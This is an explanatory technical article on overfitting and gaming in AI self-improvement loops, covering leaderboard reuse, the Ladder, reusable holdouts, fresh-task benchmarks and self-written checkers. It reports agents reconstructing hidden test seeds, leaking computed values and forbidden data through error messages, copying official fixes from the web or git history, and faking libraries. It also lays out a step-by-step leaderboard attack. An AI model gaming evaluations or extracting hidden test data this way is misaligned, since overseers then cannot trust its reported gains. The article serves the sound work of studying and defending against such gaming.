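Hidden tests are also used to detect gaming afterward, and the attempts to alter logs can make this harder. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A hidden test or a model judge can catch a false gain only if the program and the records it examines are genuine.

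## Leaderboards: how repeated scoring reveals a hidden test set

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gives entrants labeled training data and a set of test examples without their labels. Entrants submit a list of predicted labels. Kaggle immediately scores part of the list and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The rest determines the private leaderboard, which appears after the competition ends and decides the final ranking. Both parts are hidden tests, but only the public scores can guide the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes a photo-quality competition in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The public part had 3,600 examples and the private part had 8,400.

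A self-improvement loop that scores every candidate on hidden tests uses them as a public leaderboard. The tests lose value over time because each new candidate depends a little more on how earlier ones scored on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak. Its example is ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle competition that by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

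### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes *k* candidates before scoring any of them, then runs them all on the same *n* tests. Each test is pass or fail, and the tests are a random sample of the tasks that matter. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score differs from the true pass rate by more than ε with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2ε²*n*).

The probability that this happens to at least one of the *k* candidates is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ gives 2ε²*n* = ln(2*k*/δ), and therefore

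ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), all the scores are within about 16 percentage points of the true pass rates for 200 tests, and within 2.3 points for 10,000 tests. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because that number is inside a logarithm. On 200 tests, the margin is 9.6 points for one candidate, 16 for a thousand and 21 for a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

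For ARC Prize's 10,000 scores on 100 tasks, the formula gives a margin of 25 points, and even that assumes nobody used one score to prepare the next submission.

### Candidates that respond to earlier scores

In the `solver.py` example, the formula gives a margin of 22 points after 400 rounds on 100 tests, but the seed table's score is about 52 points too high. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the table because the agent chose each entry based on the result on those same tests.

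Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that has the same effect on a leaderboard. Suppose that the labels are coin flips, so no method can predict more than half of them on new data. The entrant then does the following:

1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each test example, take the label that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the resulting list.

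Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the public examples, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. For 1,000 random lists, the table compares the formula's margin with the approximate gap between the final list's public score and its true accuracy of 50%.

| Public test examples | Margin for candidates fixed in advance | Gap after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 points | 39 points |
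| 4,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 points | 7 points |

The formula holds for the 1,000 random lists, since the entrant could have written them all before seeing a score. It fails only for the last submission, whose error grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), with no logarithm around the number of submissions.

A program can carry out this attack without anyone reading the tests. It can choose each label using a hash of the input, which gives an arbitrary but repeatable answer to every test. Changing one number in the program produces a new random list of answers.

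The extra error comes from the number of candidates the loop could produce. Suppose the loop reports only whether each candidate beat the previous best, and the agent always reacts to the same reports in the same way. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, there are almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible candidates, and the formula holds only if it allows for all of them. For 10,000 tests, the margin rises from 2.3 to 19 points. For 200 tests, it exceeds 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but they show how much even one bit of feedback per round can reveal about the hidden tests.

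### The Ladder

At the time, Kaggle protected its leaderboards mainly by limiting how often entrants could submit and, to a lesser extent, by rounding scores. It rounded them to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*) even when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√*n*, or about 7 percentage points for 200 tests.

Their alternative, the Ladder, withholds most scores. They state it for error rates. For scores, where higher is better, it works as follows:

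1. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 5 points.
2. For each submission, the organizer computes the score on the hidden tests without showing it.
3. If this score beats the best score shown so far by more than η, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and shows it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again.

If the best score so far is 40 and the step is 5, the leaderboard shows 40 for a submission that scores 44 and 45 for one that scores 46. The displayed score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100, so the entrant learns almost nothing from most rounds, which greatly reduces the number of possible candidates.

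Blum and Hardt show that, after *k* submissions, the displayed score is within ε + η of the true score of the best submission so far, except with a probability of at most

exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) ln(4*k*/η) + 1).

With the best choice of η, the error is at most of the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Provably, no method can get below the order of √(ln *k*/*n*). For 10,000 tests, the inequality gives a margin of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 18 points after 100,000. The simple count is only slightly worse after 1,000 submissions, at 19 points, but guarantees nothing after 100,000. The Ladder's theoretical advantage is therefore mainly in long searches, and even there the guarantee is loose.

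It also covers only the best score. This restriction makes the Ladder possible, because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² candidates chosen in response to earlier scores. A loop that builds only on the best candidate can use the Ladder, but one that keeps an archive and chooses among many agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, needs scores that the Ladder would withhold.

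Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best, test by test, and shows the new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. On 200 tests, a candidate that fixes 12 failing tests and breaks 8 passing ones gains 2 points, which is below its threshold of about 2.2. A candidate that fixes 4 failing tests and breaks none also gains 2 points, but its threshold is about 1, so its score is shown.

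This version would block the agent that changes one seed at a time. Solving one more list and losing none is a gain of exactly one standard error, and the rule requires more. The agent could change two entries at once, but each change would have to solve a new list. That happens in about 6% of attempts at first, and in about 0.6% once only 20 lists remain unsolved.

When Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 4,000 random labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for that many random lists, while the Kaggle method gave a strongly inflated score. The two also rescored the photo-quality competition with the Ladder, and the top ten changed by only a few places. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the second test mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm.

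Many loops use small test sets, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. The Ladder also needs more tests when agents work in parallel. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. If eight agents each had their own Ladder, the loop would thus need about eight times as many tests, or the error would roughly double. A single Ladder for the whole loop avoids this, but an agent working on a promising, weaker version would then see no progress until that version beat the overall best.

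### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed a different way to ration hidden data. Its method, Thresholdout, compares an analysis's result on the training data with its result on a holdout set that the analyst cannot see. In a self-improvement loop, the visible tests could serve as the training data and the hidden tests as the holdout.

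If the visible and hidden scores differ by less than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the visible score. The agent already knows that score, so it learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the hidden score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget *B*. It also adds noise to the comparison. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops returning scores. The budget therefore lasts for many queries if the agent doesn't overfit to the visible tests, but runs out quickly if it does.

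The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the answers. With *n* hidden tests and a noise rate σ, replacing one test changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most exp(2*B*/(σ*n*)). For 10,000 tests, σ = 0.01 and a budget *B* of 10, this factor is about 1.22. Since the answers would have been almost as likely with a different test in its place, an agent can hardly fit any individual test.

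The guaranteed accuracy is modest, as it is for the Ladder. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a bound whose margin is at least the threshold divided by √β, where β is the tolerated risk. With a threshold of 2 points and β = 0.05, the margin is at least 8.9 points. Thresholdout also needs visible and hidden tests of the same kind. If the hidden tests are deliberately harder, as in *SpecBench*, the gap between an honest candidate's visible and hidden scores will also exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

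### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Overfitting appears much milder in actual competitions than in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, reports that public and private scores generally moved in parallel, though with considerable variation.

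One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that an entrant who checks only whether a submission scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, and learns little from small changes in the score. Kaggle entrants also have a good reason not to chase such changes, because the private leaderboard determines who wins.

A loop that keeps every small gain has no such reason, and it may also make far more submissions per test. In the photo-quality competition, the average team made about nine submissions against 3,600 public examples.

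For comparison, *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) had a language model write programs for six standard control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or driving a race car. Each search tried 500 candidates in ten generations and scored them on the same ten episodes. Farmer ran the winner of each generation on 100 new episodes only after the search had finished. The table gives the median scores over ten searches per task. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

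| Task | Search episodes, first and last generation | New episodes, first and last generation |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 |
| MountainCar | −120.3 → −114.9 | −119.2 → −107.1 |
| BipedalWalker | −39.6 → −7.6 | −39.3 → −7.7 |
| LunarLander | −32.8 → 258.0 | −39.0 → 214.0 |
| CarRacing | 226.1 → 775.3 | 206.7 → 691.8 |
| Acrobot | −82.0 → −74.6 | −94.8 → −101.5 |

In LunarLander and CarRacing, the gap between the search score and the score on new episodes grew, but most of the improvement was real. In Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-part pendulum, the search score rose while the score on new episodes fell. Six of the ten Acrobot searches got worse on new episodes, which could easily be chance. The gap between the scores is harder to attribute to chance, because it was already 13 points after the first generation and about 27 after the last. Ten episodes were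 probably too few to distinguish between candidates that were all fairly good.

A larger hidden set seems to have worked better in *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), where agents wrote rules for packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Each run scored 90 candidates on hidden cases, and these scores guided the search. In the scheduling task, the score is the average delay relative to a reference rule, so lower is better. The starting rule scored 1.648. With three language models, AgenticEvolve's final programs averaged 0.82 to 0.85 on the 50 hidden simulations and 0.84 to 0.86 on fresh ones. The scores of two comparison methods also worsened by at most about 0.02 on fresh simulations. Nearly all the averages got slightly worse, so some overfitting is likely, but it was tiny compared with the improvement over the starting rule.

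The Kaggle result therefore probably applies to loops that make a moderate number of submissions to a large test set. It is much weaker evidence about a loop that tries hundreds of candidates on ten tests, or about an agent that deliberately uses the scores to work out the answers.

### What else comes back with the score

Some of Peng and colleagues' agents tried to work out the hidden cases. The task description explained how the researchers had generated the cases, so an agent could generate its own from random seed 0, then seed 1 and so on, and check whether any of them reproduced the reported score. Agents tried this or a similar method in three instances and failed each time. One agent claimed to have found the right seed, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched the hidden ones, about the same as the 1.2% expected from guessing among 81 possible sizes. If the researchers had used an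 easily guessed seed, an agent could have confirmed it at once from an exact score. Choosing the seed at random from a large range prevents this without making the scores less precise.

Error messages can carry far more information than scores. A score on 100 pass-or-fail tests has only 101 possible values. But a candidate for the bin-packing task receives all 12,000 hidden items while it runs. If it stops with an error and puts the item sizes in the message, a single failed evaluation could reveal much of the test set.

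In the bin-packing and scheduling runs, the evaluator returned the full error trace and part of the program's output after a failure. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed the evaluator's location on disk. The researchers' audit found that no agent in these runs used the location. Two runs deliberately used failed evaluations to send back computed values. Both came from a version of the system in which the agents had no tool for running experiments. One agent first tested whether it would see an error message. Its next program simulated about 150 packing rules on cases it had generated and returned their ranking in the error message. The other agent's program counted events during the official evaluation and returned the counts at the end. Neither program returned any hidden item sizes.

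Agents went further in an earlier run, where they had to find a formula that fit some data. In the version without experiments, they were not supposed to have access to the data. After an error message revealed the evaluator's location, later candidates searched the folder, loaded the training file and returned the results of their calculations in error messages. The result also reached the two other agents in the run, because the system regularly passes successful programs between agents. Peng and colleagues discarded these runs and repeated them after changing the system.

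The new version reports only the type of error and the line where it occurred, plus a short explanation if the evaluator itself rejected the program. It also rejects programs that try to open files or import unapproved modules. In the repeated runs, agents made 14 further attempts to extract values from the evaluation, and none returned any data. But the candidates still ran as ordinary programs on the researchers' computer, without an operating-system sandbox. The finding that no agent obtained hidden data in the reported runs therefore relies on an audit of code, output and recorded reasoning.

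Filtering messages makes it harder for the agent to find its own mistakes. AgenticEvolve reduces this difficulty by letting the agent test programs on cases it generates itself, with the full output visible. Peng and colleagues did not measure how much the filter slowed the search.

### Accepting edits under an error budget

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it keeps an edit. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate is not enough, because a loop that runs 100 such tests on worthless edits will accept about five of them. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good raises the error rate further.

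*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that deals with both problems. It runs the current agent and the edited one on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain, using a method that stays valid however often the system checks. It then lowers this bound to allow for changes the edit makes to the distribution of results. The edit passes only if the final bound is no worse than a small tolerance.

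To cover an unlimited series of edits, the system divides a total error budget δ₀ among the tests. The *k*th test gets

δ*ₖ* = δ₀ / (3.39 *k* ln²(*k* + 1)),

and these shares add up to δ₀. With a total budget of 5%, the first test may use about 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the hundredth 0.0007%. Later edits consequently need more evidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed gain of 10 points would need about 700 paired tasks to pass the first test and 2,400 to pass the hundredth. The system's own method requires somewhat more, because it also allows for repeated checks.

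The researchers left the acceptance test out of their full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system combined. When they ran it alone on 52 software tasks, it accepted no edits. That run still solved 36 tasks, while the control run solved 29 with the same configuration. The seven-task difference was luck, but a loop that kept the higher score would have treated it as an improvement.

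The error budget also doesn't fully solve the leaderboard problem. It allows for many tests, but the usual guarantee for each test assumes that the candidate does not depend on the data used to judge it. If the loop uses the same tasks every time, an agent can base an edit on earlier results. The paper therefore leaves open whether its guarantee holds when the system proposes its own edits.

### What the remedies cost

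Most of these measures give the agent less information, so they slow honest improvement as well as overfitting.

| Remedy | What it limits | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer submissions | The number of times a candidate can respond to a score | Fewer candidates tested |
| Scores released in batches | The number of rounds of feedback | Agents work longer without new results |
| Rounded scores | Information from small changes | Small real gains disappear |
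| The Ladder | Feedback on anything but a clear new best | No guidance for weaker versions that could improve |
| Reusable holdout | Repeated use of differences between visible and hidden tests | Noisy answers, and none after the budget runs out |
| Filtered error messages | Test data sent back as text | Harder debugging |
| A final set used once | Bias in the final result | Fewer tests available for selection |
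| An error budget for accepting edits | Edits kept because of luck | Many more runs, and small real gains rejected |

Releasing scores in batches is easy when a loop tests many candidates in parallel. Suppose a loop tries 1,000 candidates in ten rounds and has 10,000 hidden tests. If it uses a new set of 1,000 tests in each round, the formula for candidates fixed in advance applies again. The margin is about 7 points, compared with 2.3 if all candidates are fixed in advance and 19 in the worst case with one bit of feedback after each candidate.

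A final set needs fewer tests because it scores only one candidate. About 740 tests are enough for a margin of 5 points with 95% confidence. Farmer's 100 new episodes served as a final set because no result from them influenced the search. They would no longer be one if someone used them to pick the best generation, because the winning score would then be partly luck.

The same happens more slowly when developers change the loop after a disappointing final score and rerun it with the same final set. Each run uses the set only once, but over many runs the developers end up using its scores to search for a better loop. They then need new tests to get an unbiased final result.

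## LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench: scoring again on new tasks

A developer who has used up a test set can take new tests from programming contests, which produce new problems every week, and from open-source projects, which fix new bugs every day. Fresh tasks are those that appeared after a candidate, and the language model behind it, stopped changing, so the model cannot have learned their solutions in training and no earlier round of the search can have fitted them. LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench use fresh tasks to compare language models. A developer can also use them to check whether a self-improvement loop's gains were real.

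### Dated problems and dated bugs

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labeled each one with its contest date. It scored each model on problems published after the model's training data ended, or after the model's release if the developer had not disclosed that date. A much higher score on the earlier problems suggests that the model had seen their solutions.

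One of DeepSeek's models solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode, but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so the monthly scores are noisy, and the later problems could have been harder. But several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, had no comparable drop over the same months. Scores on problems from a second site, AtCoder, also stayed fairly level. The most likely explanation is that the training data for the DeepSeek model and GPT-4o included LeetCode solutions.

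*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to real software. Its automated pipeline searches GitHub for issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) and the code changes that resolved them. It keeps a task only if at least one of the project's tests fails before the official change and passes after it. The leaderboard flags any result that includes issues created before the model's release. Every model works in the same scaffold and attempts each task five times.

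The first results compared older models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | March–April 2025 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Every model did worse on the newer tasks, but those tasks may have been harder, or some may have been impossible to solve from their descriptions. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison. The later version scored 4.5 points higher than the earlier one on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the newer tasks. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a general rise in difficulty doesn't explain well why the gain disappeared. But the published percentages imply that there were only about 105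 newer tasks, so the comparison could have missed a real gain of a few points.

### SWE-rebench in 2026

Later batches show how much scores can change between months. The table combines the news site AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* report for February 2026 with its earlier one for January.

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
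| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |

The same four models gained 13 to 21 points in a month. The February tasks may have been easier, but the organizers also dropped a limit of 80 steps per task, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*. A loop that scored a parent in January and an identical child in February would have recorded a large improvement.

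AI Productivity also reports that the top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the February tasks. It takes the wider spread as a sign that some models had trained on the older tasks. But six points on 57 tasks is a difference of three or four tasks, which could easily be luck.

The organizers have since moved to larger batches. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update covered March, April and part of May 2026 with 110 new tasks.

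### How solutions to old tasks leak

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a public test set of 500 problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI's audit behind that decision, published in the post *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

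That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that caused trouble. The two faults also reinforce each other. If a test requires a detail that the description leaves out, such as the exact name of a function, a model that has memorized the official fix can supply it, while a model that solves the problem from the description may fail.

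Agents can also find a solution while they work. A task from a public project includes a copy of the project from before the fix, but the copy may include later history, and the fix itself is on the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by the company Cursor, which used a model to check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the official fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history.

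Cursor then repeated the tests in a strict harness that removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries (public stores of software libraries).

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
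| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | Drop of less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models, and recommends private benchmarks such as its own. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points compared with 14.1 for Opus 4.8, so the result does not favor the company. Part of the gap came from outdated copies of the tasks, which still included later history that SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed from their own copies.

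On SWE-bench Multilingual, the leak changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but lower in the strict one. A loop that used the standard harness to choose between them would have kept Composer 2.5, which was better at finding leaked answers.

The share of copied solutions overstates how much copying inflated the score, because an agent may look up a fix it did not need. The auditor concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks anyway. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar proportion in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked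 the site.

New tasks protect against memorized solutions, but agents may still look up the answers. SWE-rebench can create a task only after developers have published the fix, so the answer is online before any agent sees the task. In the talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) therefore lists blocking access to existing solutions as a requirement for a reliable test. Agents can sometimes find a fix even when they can reach only a short list of permitted sites. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reports that models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 sometimes found fixes in the source files of software packages, and a package registry like those in Cursor's strict harness may offer a later release that contains the fix.

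Dan and colleagues let agents connect only to the server that runs the language model. Some agents that could not download a library made a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. These attempts passed in the agent's own container but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy.

### Scoring parent and child again

A loop can apply the same method to its own history. Suppose it kept a child because the child scored higher than its parent on the tests that guide the search. Some time later, the developer can check this decision as follows:

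1. Freeze both versions, along with the language model, the time and token limits, and the scoring code.
2. Collect tasks that appeared after both versions and the model behind them were final.
3. Run both versions on all of these tasks, with the network restricted and the results out of the agents' reach.
4. Compare the two versions task by task.
5. If the child's advantage has disappeared, demote it, so that the search builds on the parent again.

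Freezing the conditions matters because changing them can change the score on its own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research organization's own runs of the benchmark, reports that scores rose significantly after the organization upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI evaluated the main models again after the upgrade.

Scoring the parent on the new tasks also controls for difficulty. If both versions score 20 points lower, the new tasks are probably harder, and the child's improvement may be real. If the parent falls by 10 points and the child by 20, the child has lost 10 points of its advantage over the parent. Even a child that didn't game the tests will usually lose some of its advantage, because the loop selected it partly for a lucky score.

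When a developer demotes a child in a loop with an archive, the child's descendants still contain the same edit, so the developer also has to score them again or remove the edit from them.

### What 50 fresh tasks can show

If an agent solves a share *p* of all such tasks, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 50, the standard error is √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points. If parent and child are scored on separate sets of 50 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 7.07 = 10 points. A child that is truly 5 points better would then score no better than its parent about 31% of the time.

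Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this error, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which the two disagree affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the child solves and *c* the number that only the parent solves, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose both versions solve 23 of the 50 tasks, the child alone solves five more, the parent alone solves two, and neither solves the other 20. The child is 6 points ahead, with a standard error of √6.82/50, or about 5.2 points. That is roughly half the error of the unpaired comparison, but the gain could still be luck.

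Pairing helps less when an agent's success varies a lot between attempts. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained about 32% of the variation in success, the model and scaffold together explained about 3%, and the remaining 65% depended on the particular attempt. If the 32% also applied to a parent and child with solve rates near 50%, pairing would reduce the error from 10 points to about 8.2. Repeating the attempts, as SWE-rebench does, can reduce the error further.

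| Comparison | Standard error with 50 tasks | Real 5-point gain appears as no gain | Tasks needed for an error of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one attempt each | 10 points | 31% | 800 |
| Same tasks, one attempt each | 8.2 points | 27% | about 540 |
| Same tasks, five attempts each | 3.7 points at best | 9% at best | about 110 at best |

The last row assumes that all the remaining variation is luck, which repeated attempts average out. But some of that variation comes from two systems being good at different tasks, and repetition does not remove it. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a real gain of 5 points would typically be two standard errors above zero. Even in the best case, reaching that standard error takes 1,100 attempts for a single decision.

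A rule that used 50 tasks and demoted every child without a visible gain would therefore discard many real improvements. Demoting only the children that do clearly worse than their parents would keep most of the false improvements. The developer can instead wait and combine several batches. Each child is compared with its parent on the same batch, so the differences can be averaged even if one month's tasks are harder than the next month's.

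### A new task with an old flaw

If the old and new tests share a flaw, a child that exploits it, like the solver that returns the target, keeps its advantage over the parent. Re-scoring then appears to confirm the improvement.

Careful repair reduces such flaws but does not eliminate them. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 23 of them. One was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 tested queries. The same audit examined 384 solutions that had passed the tests on tasks from SWE-rebench's second edition and confirmed that nine (2.3%) were wrong. The 23% is the share of sampled tasks that a deliberate search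 could exploit, whereas the 2.3% is the share of passing solutions that were confirmed wrong.

Fresh tasks are especially likely to have such flaws because people have had little time to check them. SWE-rebench uses a language model to estimate whether a task's tests are sound. Its estimates were right in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) started from tasks in the second edition and needed a separate process to repair defects in their descriptions and tests. A developer can wait for such repairs, but new models may train on the published solutions in the meantime.

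### Limited supply and aging

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) contains 32,079 tasks linked to issues, from 3,617 projects in 20 languages, but most tasks in a collection like this are too old to be fresh for a new model. The curated leaderboard set held 860 Python tasks in June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*), and the 110 tasks from the spring of 2026 amount to about 45 a month. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to collect the 800 tasks in the first row of the table. A loop that produces hundreds of candidates a day can therefore use fresh tasks only for occasional checks on the few versions it builds on most.

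Tasks can also come from private code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes a set taken from startups' private code, so an agent cannot look up the solutions on the web. These tasks are not necessarily new, and each use reveals a little about them, as each submission to a leaderboard does.

A fresh set of tasks begins to lose reliability as a test at the first demotion, because the loop has then used its scores for selection. Switching to a new language model can make the set unreliable faster, because the new model may have trained on the tasks and their fixes. The developer then has to collect a new batch of tasks that postdate the new model and run the parent again on that batch.

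## Tests and scoring programs written by the system itself

Contest problems and fixed bugs come with tests written by other people, but most tasks given to agents have no tests, and writing them is slow. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) note that experts spent several hours on each task and its checker in MCPMark, a benchmark in which agents change files, databases and websites. If a loop has no checker, a language model can write one. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to write tests for its own programs and revise the programs in response. The agent could continue for more than 20 rounds per problem, although it was trained with only three rounds.

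### When the solution and the test share a mistake

Suppose the agent in the `solver.py` example must also write `evaluate.py`, and it wrongly assumes a number may be used twice. For the list 5, 8 and the target 10, its solver returns 5 and 5, and its checker accepts the answer. More tests do not help, because the agent works out their expected results from the same assumption. The errors are correlated, so a test is most likely to be wrong on the cases that the program also gets wrong. The checker's flaw then benefits the candidate even though the agent did not try to exploit it.

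*Reflexion* (2023) includes an early measurement of how often self-written tests accept wrong programs. Its agent used up to six self-written tests per programming problem. Among the programs that passed all of them, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems. These rates depend on how often the agent wrote correct programs as well as on the quality of its tests.

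A calculation with assumed rates shows how strong this dependence is. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct. The tests pass 95% of the correct ones and 16% of the wrong ones, so they accept 190 correct and 128 wrong candidates. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

190 / (190 + 128) ≈ 60%.

| Correct before testing | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96% |
| 20% | 60% |
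| 2% | 11% |

A loop tends to move down this table as it runs, because real improvements become rarer once the easy ones are gone.

A second set of tests with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 60% to about 90% if its errors were independent of the first set's. If the same model wrote both sets and misread the task the same way each time, the second set could accept the same 128 wrong candidates, and the share would stay at 60%.

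Searching for candidates that pass can further lower the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose the loop gives every candidate up to five tries, and each revision leaves a wrong candidate wrong but gives it a new 16% chance of passing. About 58% of the wrong candidates (1 − 0.84⁵) then pass. The loop accepts roughly 465 wrong candidates and all 200 correct ones, so 30% of the accepted candidates are correct. A loop that builds on passing candidates also copies their mistakes, and a child with its parent's mistake will usually pass the same tests. Revisions can also repair wrong candidates, which raises the share again.

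### The Infinity Machine's three checks

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that can choose an open problem, write a program to score solutions and search for a better one. A fixed part, the kernel, runs the scoring programs and holds the hidden data, the budget and the archive. The system may edit its own prompts, tools and notes, together called the genome. The kernel accepts an edit only if scores on two sets of tasks do not fall noticeably and the cost rises by no more than half. The one edit that reached this test raised scores slightly but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The original genome therefore produced all the reported discoveries.

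When an agent writes the scoring program, the system checks it in three ways:

1. **Calibration.** The agent supplies at least four solutions with known outcomes, and the kernel runs the scoring program on them. Valid solutions must get their stated values. Invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution.
2. **Adversarial audit.** A new agent with internet access checks that the problem is still open and the stated record is current. It also writes invalid solutions designed to get a high score. The kernel runs each of these itself, and the audit fails if the scoring program accepts any of them.
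3. **Blind re-check.** After the search, another agent receives the problem statement and the best solution, but not the scoring program. It writes its own checker, and the kernel compares the two results.

Ganesan ran this process three times without intervening. The kernel replayed 18 to 24 exploit files per audit, and the scoring programs accepted none of them, so the audits found no exploitable flaw. The first audit did find a factual error. The task was to find the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits are lost. The agent had used a record of 215 words from a paper, but a public leaderboard already listed a set of 223. With the wrong record, the system could have rediscovered a known set and reported it as new.

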